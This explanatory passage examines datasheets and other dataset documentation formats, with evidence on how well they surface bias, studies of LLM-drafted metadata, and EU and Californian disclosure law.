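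The comparison with electronics is weaker for bias. A laboratory can measure a resistor by a standard method, and the International Electrotechnical Commission has more than ten standards for resistors alone. No such test shows whether a dataset represents the right people, because that depends on whom the finished system will serve. Manufacturers also have a strong reason to state a component's limits, since they may be liable if it fails in a use they didn't rule out. Gebru and colleagues note that AI failures are often harder to see.

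### Two kinds of reader

The 2021 journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* is meant for both the makers and the users of a dataset. It encourages makers to think about their assumptions and the harm the data might do, and gives users the information to decide whether the dataset suits their task. Makers should read the questions about contents and collection before they gather any data, while they can still change their plans, and answer them afterwards.

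The team revised the questions for about two years and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. Staff tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the team spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the team also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead, which spared dataset makers from making legal judgements.

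The 2018 draft included a question that directly addressed whether the data put any social group at a disadvantage. The 2021 list leaves that question out, and its closest question is whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment in future uses. Makers can answer that without admitting that their data are already biased.

### The seven parts

The 2021 version has 57 questions in seven parts. Each part ends with "Any other comments?", so 50 of the questions are about something specific. The table paraphrases the question in each part that bears most on bias.

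| Part | Questions | The most relevant question | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | Why did you create the dataset, and for which task? | Someone plans to use the data for a task they don't fit |
| Composition | 16 | Which groups of people does it identify, and how are they distributed? | Representation bias |
| Collection | 12 | Did you observe the data, ask people for them or infer them, and did you check them? | Labels that are guesses, or a proxy for what matters |
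| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | Did you process the data, for example by removing items? | A filter that may have kept less of one group |
| Uses | 6 | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment, and what could a user do about it? | A weakness that the makers already know about |
| Distribution | 7 | Will people outside your organisation get the data? | Outsiders can't check the data for bias |
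| Maintenance | 8 | Will you correct labelling errors, or add and delete items? | Known errors, or an outdated picture of the world, will remain |

The questions about **motivation** also cover who paid for the dataset. They matter most when someone reuses old records, as the company behind the hospital program did with insurance claims. A datasheet alone might not have prevented that program's bias, because the company knew it was predicting cost.

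**Composition** is the longest part. Makers should state the shares of different groups, whether the dataset is a representative sample of something larger, and how they checked. They can skip the questions about groups if the dataset doesn't relate to people, but Gebru's team wanted "relate to people" read broadly. Any text that people wrote counts, including a web corpus.

The team's example datasheet covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of 13,233 news photographs used to study face recognition. It records that 22.5% of the people in the photographs were women, 83.5% were white, and 1.57% were aged 20 or under. Anyone testing a program for use in schools could tell from the last figure that they needed other pictures. These figures came from a later study, not from the collection's makers. Paid online workers guessed each person's age, sex and race.

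The same example shows that an answer can easily fail to address its question. One question is whether the data reveal sensitive facts such as people's race. The answer is only that nothing is confidential because the pictures came from the news, even though the datasheet itself gives a breakdown by race.

The questions on **collection** cover who gathered the data, over what period, for how much pay and by what sampling method. Knowing the sampling method could help readers spot shortcuts such as the rulers in the surgeons' photographs.

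In the **preprocessing** section, dataset makers should also say whether they saved the raw data. If they did, others can measure what a filter removed and perhaps put some of it back. The **uses** section includes a question about tasks the dataset should not be used for.

**Distribution** has less to do with bias, but it determines who can check the data for bias. Outsiders can't check the unreleased data behind CLIP, for example. **Maintenance** includes a question about published corrections, which would be useful for collections such as the chest X-rays in which researchers found signs of frequent labelling errors.

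#### What full answers can still leave out

The makers of a dataset could answer all 57 questions in a datasheet truthfully without revealing that a filter had treated groups unequally. The composition question covers each group's share of the finished dataset, and the preprocessing question covers what the makers did to the data. Neither requires them to report each group's share before filtering or the fraction of each group that the filter kept.

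False associations, like the one between sex and occupation in the filtered hospital photographs, can also go unnoticed. The makers would have to count combinations of sex and occupation to reveal that one, and no question specifically requires this. Gebru and colleagues expect makers to adapt the list, so a careful team could add both counts.

A datasheet for the training data doesn't cover later choices, such as the decision threshold a police force sets. Model cards, which Google researchers proposed as a follow-up, document a trained model's intended uses and test results. IBM's factsheets describe a whole AI service, including whether its datasets have datasheets.

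### A vague answer and a useful one

The earlier example began with 100,000 items, 20% of them about group B, and a filter reduced that share to 14.3%. Here are two invented sets of answers about the filtered collection.

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups does the dataset identify, and how are they distributed? | The data cover a wide variety of people. | 72,000 items (85.7%) are about group A and 12,000 (14.3%) about group B. A classifier assigned the groups. Two people checked 500 items and disagreed with it on 15. |
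| Did you remove any items? | We applied standard quality filters. | A quality filter removed 16,000 of 100,000 items. It kept 90% of those about A and 60% of those about B, which had made up 20% of the collection. |
| Did you save the raw data? | Please contact us. | Yes. Anyone can download the rejected items, with the filter's score for each. |
| Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? | Like all datasets, this one may contain biases. | A model may make more errors about B. We haven't tested this. |

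The vague answers may all be true, but they would be equally true if group B made up 2% of the data or 40%.

Suppose an engineer is building a system for a population that is 20% group B. The engineer knows from the useful answers that the filter rejected 8,000 items about B, and can read a sample of them. If the sample looks fine, putting back 6,000 items would give B 18,000 of 90,000 items, or 20%. This would lower the error on B from 7.7% to 7.2% under the error formula used earlier, assuming that the restored items are as good as the others.

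If most of the rejected items are junk, the engineer could instead give the remaining items about B more weight, or collect new ones. If the system will serve only group A, using the data as they are may be reasonable.

The engineer needs to know the share before filtering. With only the 14.3% figure, they couldn't tell whether the original source had little material about B or the filter had removed much of it, and changing the filter would help only in the second case.

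Answers like these take work, because the makers have to label the rejected items as well as the ones they kept, which they often can't do. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that finding bias may require demographic labels that makers don't have, sometimes for privacy reasons. Totals for the whole group may still be available. For example, a well-known collection of emails from the energy company Enron doesn't include each employee's demographics, but there are figures for the workforce as a whole.

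### What other formats add

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed **data statements** in 2018 for collections of text and speech. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) lists their fields: why the makers chose these texts, the variety of language, who spoke or wrote it and in what situation, who labelled it, the kind of text, and where it came from. A datasheet covers some of this, but it has no question about which dialects the labellers speak. This omission could matter a great deal for a toxicity classifier, because it learns its labellers' attitudes towards a dialect.

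A data statement can be as vague as a datasheet. The one for *NatCS* (2023), a set of customer support conversations, gives the language as American English. It says only that the speakers included men and women "from a variety of age ranges", and it repeats this for the annotators. A developer can't tell whether any of the speakers used African American English.

*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) is much more specific. Its four annotators were African American students aged 20 to 28 who spoke the dialect, and two of them were graduate students in sociolinguistics. They earned $18 to $27 an hour. According to the statement, one source is a collection of tweets, some of which may not be by African Americans.

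Even "unknown" can be a useful answer. *DaN+* (2021), a Danish dataset, lists the gender, age, ethnicity and social class of its social media authors as unknown. Readers can't mistake that for evidence of balance, as they might with "a variety". It is also best to write the statement while making the dataset. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that a statement written later still has value but will usually be worse, because people lose information over time.

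**Dataset nutrition labels** and Google's early data cards record less than a full datasheet, so they are easier to fit into a company's existing routine. A later version of the nutrition label adopted some of the datasheet questions. According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the version of **Data Cards** that Pushkarna and colleagues published in 2022 focuses on where data came from, how they were collected, whom they represent and what ethical issues they raise. A busy team is more likely to read a summary like this than 50 answers, but it has less room for details such as keep rates.

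**Croissant** turns documentation into a file that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version as having 30 fields. Ten cover basics such as the name, creator and licence. The other 20 are "responsible AI" fields, which cover topics such as collection, preprocessing, annotation, limitations and suitable uses. Large dataset-sharing platforms, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, support the format. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made the responsible-AI metadata compulsory for datasets submitted in 2026.

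A program can use these fields to search thousands of datasets, or to reject a submission that leaves one empty. But several of the fields that matter most for bias are written in prose, and a check for empty fields would accept an entry as vague as "We applied standard quality filters" in the preprocessing field.

### Should software write the documentation?

The 2021 version of *Datasheets for Datasets* says the process of creating a datasheet is "not intended to be automated", because automation would defeat the aim of making people think about their dataset. The 2018 draft was more open to tools and suggested a survey that would automatically assemble a datasheet from answers the dataset's makers supplied.

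The main argument for automation is the number of datasets. Hugging Face has over 500,000 public datasets, and people added more than 32,000 a month in 2025, so Arda and colleagues argue that writing metadata by hand can't keep up. Organisations would need even more datasheets if they followed *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without one. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes an earlier use of language models to extract datasheet-style information from papers.

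Arda's team tested 24 systems that read a paper about a dataset and fill in the Croissant fields. The best, which gave the whole paper to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one step, scored 0.709 out of 1 against records that people had checked. It scored 0.752 on the basic fields and 0.687 on the responsible-AI ones. Splitting the job into several steps or among several agents made the results worse. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't extract information, such as a keep rate, that a paper doesn't report. In the papers whose records people had checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer to extract, compared with 11.9% of the basic ones.

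Other tools have the same problem. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) generated cards for 48 models and found that quality depended strongly on supporting material, especially papers. Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft each card separately. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations, mostly because the models had so little evidence to work with. Zhang's team also found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source.

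When a language model lacks evidence about a dataset, its description may include made-up details. In *Less Is More?*, Gan, Das and colleagues (2026) had four small language models describe 252 public datasets from London. Given only the title of a dataset about child poverty, one model wrote a fluent description with invented data sources. Another language model judged the descriptions, and usually rated those written from the title alone above those written from the title and column names. It also rated machine-written descriptions above the publishers' own for 73–93% of the datasets, depending on which model wrote them, though the researchers warn that a language model judge may simply favour that style of writing. Such a judge could therefore rate a made-up caveat about bias above an accurate but terse one.

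Much of this disagreement comes from thinking about different readers. Someone choosing between thousands of old datasets would benefit from a mostly accurate summary, and the people who made those datasets may be impossible to reach. But a tool that works from the published paper is used too late to make anyone reconsider how they collect or filter the data. So the argument for writing datasheets by hand is strongest for new datasets, provided the makers think about the questions rather than paste in standard phrases.

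Arda's team suggests a compromise in which software drafts the metadata and people correct it, but people may accept too much of the draft. The team's own reference records began as drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at least three people then checked field by field. When the researchers repeated the process for ten papers with drafts from a different model, they found signs that the original records had favoured the model that drafted them. Ten papers are too few to show how large this effect is, but the risk is a reason for dataset makers to write down what they know about bias before they see a draft.

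Software may be more useful for counting items in a dataset than for writing the datasheet. A program that filters a corpus could also record how many items about each group it keeps at every step, which nobody could do by hand for billions of pages. It would need another classifier to guess which group each item is about, and the dataset's makers would have to check those guesses, because they can be as unreliable as the dialect program's guesses on C4.

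## Does documentation reduce bias in practice?

Documentation can help engineers notice bias in a dataset, but the studies described here didn't measure bias in finished systems, so they can't show that documentation makes systems less biased. When Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, they suggested that datasheets could help reduce unwanted bias. For that to happen, someone has to write an accurate datasheet, an engineer has to read it and make a different decision because of it, and that decision has to change how the system treats people.

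If each of these five steps succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, a datasheet would change the system in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of cases. A rule that made every developer write one would raise this only to 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows why we can't infer much about the final result from strong evidence about one step.

### Do people write documentation?

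The most popular datasets usually have some documentation, but many others have none. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were public on Hugging Face in March 2023. The platform gives dataset makers a template for a "dataset card", which is shorter than a datasheet but covers some of the same topics. Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any content, and another 27% had an empty card.

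Those 30.9% of datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads, so users mostly download datasets that have cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, but a popular dataset also gives its makers more reason to document it, and the study can't separate the two effects.

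Makers wrote least in the template's section on social impact, biases and other limitations, which made up 2.1% of the text on the 100 most popular cards. Length is a crude measure, since a maker can report in about ten words that women make up 14% of a dataset. Some of the cards that discussed bias did include facts of this kind, such as that women were mostly under half of the speakers in one dataset's recordings. On another card, the makers warned only that the social biases of the time might appear in the data, which a reader could have guessed.

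Conferences can demand more documentation than a website can. NeurIPS has had a separate track for dataset papers since 2021 and asks their authors for documentation. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 papers from this track with papers in scientific data journals. It reports that 58% of the NeurIPS papers documented social concerns, against 12% of the journal papers, and that 65% documented limits on how far the data generalise, against 8%. The conference's rules probably explain some of this gap, but the subjects may too, since a journal that publishes measurements of soil or stars has fewer social concerns to report.

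Stricter rules didn't clearly lead to better documentation. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) scored 60 datasets from the track on 18 points, such as whether the makers explained how they collected the data and whether they had considered ethical problems. Two reviewers assessed each of the last 30 datasets, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The best met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. The median fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, although NeurIPS had added requirements in the meantime. The share with structured documentation, such as a datasheet or data statement, fell from 80% to 50%.

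With ten datasets from each year, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 80% to 50% about a third of the time, so it is safer to say that Bhardwaj and colleagues found no sign of improvement than that documentation got worse. The overall scores also don't measure how well makers document bias. All 30 datasets failed on two points: a statement of how the makers' backgrounds might have influenced the work, and a measurement of the dataset's environmental footprint, which has nothing to do with bias.

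By 2025, NeurIPS required authors to supply a file in the machine-readable Croissant format. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 accepted dataset papers had a file that software could retrieve. Of the 71 that didn't, 69 had no public link to a dataset. Nearly all the papers with a link (423 of 425) had the file.

But the rule was easy to follow because platforms such as Hugging Face can generate a basic file automatically. Arda and colleagues point out that these tools fill in only information available from the data files, such as their structure. They can't supply the makers' reasons for choosing a source or identify whom a filter removed. Coverage of the "responsible AI" fields, compulsory since 2026, is very uneven. In the 602 dataset papers that Arda's team studied, over 90% described limitations and suitable uses, but fewer than 25% said when the data were collected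 or what was missing from them. Software extracted most of these answers without a human check, so the percentages are approximate.

Other conferences have looser rules. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICML and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, required no datasheet or checklist for datasets. Language conferences encouraged datasheets. The main computer vision conferences neither required nor encouraged them, although face datasets have caused some of the best-known problems in that field.

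### Is the documentation accurate and specific?

None of the studies above compared the documents with the data they describe. Yang's team searched cards for section titles and checked whether any text followed. Bhardwaj's reviewers read what the makers had written, and Arda's records contain only what a paper states. A datasheet that misstated a group's share of the data would have passed all three checks.

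Checking such a figure needn't be expensive. Suppose a datasheet says that 14.3% of the items are about group B. A reader could label 400 items chosen at random and work out the share among them. The margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.143 × 0.857 / 400) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to catch a datasheet whose true figure is 5%, though not one whose true figure is 13%. The reader needs access to the data, and for text about people or photographs of them, the labels may themselves be unreliable.

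Critics complain more often that documentation is vague than that it is inaccurate. Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets describe data without judging their quality, because the questions are open-ended and come with no standard for a good answer. A busy conference reviewer can see that the form has been filled in but has no agreed way to decide whether the answers are adequate, so authors can satisfy the rules with superficial answers. Winata and colleagues also say that people who use datasets seldom consult datasheets, though they didn't measure this.

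Their remedy is a scoring guide with ten headings, which people or a language model can apply to a paper. They tried it on 100 NeurIPS submissions. A guide like this would expose a vague answer such as "We applied standard quality filters", but it is less suited to finding bias. The researchers compare their guide with existing formats on points such as sources, annotation, quality checks, originality and languages, but not on whether a format records each group's share. A single score also can't settle whether a dataset represents the right people, because that depends on where someone will use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues wanted makers to think about their data, but scoring may lead makers to focus on earning points instead.

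*TEDI* (2025) takes a similar approach to ethics. It breaks documentation down into 143 questions whose answers others can verify, so that researchers can compare datasets. It applies the questions to over 100 datasets that combine media such as text, images and sound, and concludes that many popular ones don't meet minimum ethical standards. It also finds a tension between size and ethics, as one would expect if makers of very large datasets can't ask each person for consent or look at each item.

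Datasheets are meant to help the engineers who build models, but these engineers have complained about dataset documentation too. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, according to which the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data", though "never" is probably too strong.

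#### What happened when practitioners answered the questions

One reason for vague answers is that makers don't always see what the questions are for. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 14 people from four teams at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. The researchers interviewed each participant, asked them to fill in a 15-page form with 51 questions from "Datasheets for Datasets" about a dataset they had recently used, and then interviewed them again.

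The participants thought documentation was useful, mainly because it helps colleagues find a dataset and start working with it. But they didn't connect the questions with fairness or other harms, even though several questions are about these topics. They thought more about whether they had permission to use the data than about whether they should use it. They also found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

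This may be a side effect of spreading the ethical questions through the form. Staff who answer a question may still not see why it is there. Heger and colleagues recommend telling people more directly how a feature of a dataset could cause harm and what they could do about it.

Many participants considered the code that produces a dataset to be its best documentation, because a separate document soon goes out of date. But code doesn't show what a filter removes in practice, which is the most important information for assessing bias. Anyone could see from C4's filtering code that it used a blocklist, but somebody had to run the filter and count the results to learn that the blocklist removed some dialects far more than others.

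The study doesn't show how well datasheets work under good conditions, and Heger's team didn't intend it to. The participants' datasets already existed when they received the questions, which came all at once and without advice on which to skip. Ten of the 14 chose a dataset that grows continuously, while datasheets are designed for ones that rarely change. Only two were preparing data for people outside the company. The participants also wanted software to answer as many of the questions as possible.

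### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with a small randomised experiment. The 23 participants were machine learning engineers, data scientists or students of the subject. They had to plan a system that would detect faces on an imaginary jewellery chain's security cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

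Everyone received the same description of the task and the same 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected to be unbalanced. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants also received a datasheet, which said that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that people in the photographs might not have agreed to their use. The participants worked for about 25 minutes and said aloud what they were thinking. Boyd recorded whether they raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about one.

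| | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical problem unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Raised biased training data unprompted | 5 | 4 |
| Suggested replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven participants who had the datasheet opened it without encouragement. Of the seven who raised a problem, four first did so while looking at the datasheet. One worked out that the photographs would have the same mix of people as the website they came from. Another stopped at a phrase about demographic representativeness and remembered that image software often has trouble with darker skin.

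The groups were too small for the results to settle much. If datasheets made no difference, the datasheet group would still come out at least this far ahead on the first measure about 15% of the time by chance. On biased training data, the groups differed by only one person. The datasheet stated that the source was mostly white and male, yet six of the eleven people who had it either raised the matter only in the interview or never raised it. Boyd also coded the recordings personally and could see from them who had a datasheet.

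Two features of the experiment may have made the difference look smaller than it would usually be. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias. The engineers could also see that nearly all of the 171 faces were white. With 13 million pictures, they would have had to count, and they would have learned much more from a datasheet than from a quick look.

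A direct question worked better than the datasheet. After the session, Boyd asked general questions about the plan and then whether the participant had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, 22 of the 23 had named at least one, including everyone without a datasheet. The exception had a datasheet but didn't open it. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by asking its engineers about bias at the right moment, although Boyd warns that people could start answering "no" out of habit if the question came up at every meeting.

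#### From noticing to deciding

The evidence that datasheets change decisions is in the last row of the table. All four people who suggested replacing the photographs were in the datasheet group, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the datasheet had no influence. This is suggestive, but it is one of many comparisons a reader could pick out after seeing the results.

The participants who noticed the imbalance proposed different fixes, and some suggested more than one. Four wanted the training data to match the shops' customers or locations, and four wanted equal numbers from each group. Two suggested matching the population of the United States, one suggested matching the criminal population, and two wanted whatever mix would make the system about equally accurate for everyone. These targets would produce very different datasets, and a datasheet can't show which one to use.

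Some of the proposed methods were poor. Two people considered darkening photographs of white people to make up for the lack of photographs of people with darker skin. One soon dropped the idea because faces differ in more than skin colour, but the other looked for software to do it automatically. Nobody built a system, so the experiment can't show which plans would have been carried out in a job with a manager, a budget and a deadline.

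### From a decision to a different system

In software engineering, a decision usually reaches the people who build and test the product as a requirement, a checkable statement of what the system must do. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, examined whether documentation contains the information needed to write requirements. They analysed more than 1,200 sentences from ten datasheets and ten model cards, and rewrote the relevant ones as requirements in three standard formats.

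One of these formats, EARS, uses a few fixed sentence patterns. Suppose that, according to its datasheet, only 1.57% of the people in a face dataset are aged 20 or under. Nobody has to act on this fact, but an engineer could turn it into a requirement: "If the person appears to be under 21, then the system shall send the match to a trained member of staff." A tester can then check whether the finished system does this.

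Peng and colleagues found a lot of usable information, along with repetition and uneven detail. They had looked for good examples, so ordinary documents probably contain less usable information. They also did the rewriting themselves, and didn't follow a company to see whether its engineers would do the same or whether the resulting product was any fairer.

None of these studies compared bias in finished systems built with and without datasheets. Such a comparison would be possible. Researchers could give many teams the same data and task, give half of them a datasheet, and measure the gap in errors between groups in every system. The number of teams needed in each half is roughly

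n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the reduction in the gap that the researchers hope to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the gap from one team to another. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap typically varied by 2 percentage points between teams and a datasheet reduced it by 1, the experiment would need 63 teams in each half, or 126 in all. Boyd's experiment took 23 people about an hour each. Building and testing 126 systems would cost far more, which may be one reason why researchers have tended to study the earlier steps.

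### What developers of the largest models disclose

For most of the largest models, the first step is missing because developers publish little about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

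The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. IBM's result suggests that a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business.

The index measures openness, not fairness. A company could publish everything about a badly skewed dataset and score well. Outsiders could then at least find the skew, as they did with C4. With a closed dataset, they can only test the finished model, and it is hard to tell from those tests where a bias came from.

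### What the law requires

European law requires checks for bias in the data behind some AI systems. The public summaries of training data that the EU and California require are more useful to copyright holders than to people looking for bias.

**Article 10 of the EU AI Act** covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The data used to train and test them must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. In some cases they may use sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, if they can't find or correct the bias without it. Developers often can't write an informative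 datasheet because they don't know who is in their data, and this exception partly removes that obstacle.

Article 10 also makes developers state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developer of a program like the one that chose hospital patients by their predicted costs would have to write down that it was treating cost as a measure of illness, and somebody might object. The Act's list of technical documents for high-risk systems mentions datasheets by name. Developers have to show these documents to the authorities, but they don't have to publish them.

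Under the original text, these duties were to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of changes proposed in November 2025, would postpone them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. It would also let more developers use sensitive information to look for bias. Even on the original timetable, Article 10 would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short a time to measure its effect on finished systems.

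**The EU's public summary** is a separate duty for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They must fill in a template the Commission published in July 2025. It covers the main sources of the training data, including the websites that supplied the most text, and what the developer did to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Under the Act, the summary should help copyright holders, among others. The template doesn't require developers to report what share of each group's material a filter removed.

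The Act asks these developers for something closer to that in a different document, their technical documentation, which must describe how they cleaned and filtered the data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. They have to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Regulators may therefore learn things about a model's data that the researchers most likely to find a problem can't see.

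**California's AB 2013** has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The law lists a dozen subjects for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of items, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, but it doesn't list bias. Developers must say whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose, but "We removed low-quality pages to improve the model" would seem to meet that requirement without disclosing whom the filter affected.

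### Bad targets and bad thresholds

A system with a perfect datasheet can still be very biased, because the datasheet doesn't cover later choices such as the hospital program's target or the British police's threshold.

Model cards fill part of this gap because they document the trained model. Under the original 2019 template, a card should report the decision threshold and test results for separate groups and combinations of groups, such as older women. For the police software, separate results would show the difference in false positive rates between white people and Black women, which an overall rate would hide. Similarly, the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

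However, testing a model separately on each group can miss a poorly chosen prediction target. A model card that reported how accurately the hospital program predicted cost would have shown almost no difference in accuracy between Black and white patients. A model card helps with this problem only if developers test the model against what people actually care about, and they may have chosen the proxy because they had no good record of it.

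To reduce bias, a test that compares groups also has to influence whoever sets the threshold. British police chiefs already knew about the bias when they went back to the lower threshold.
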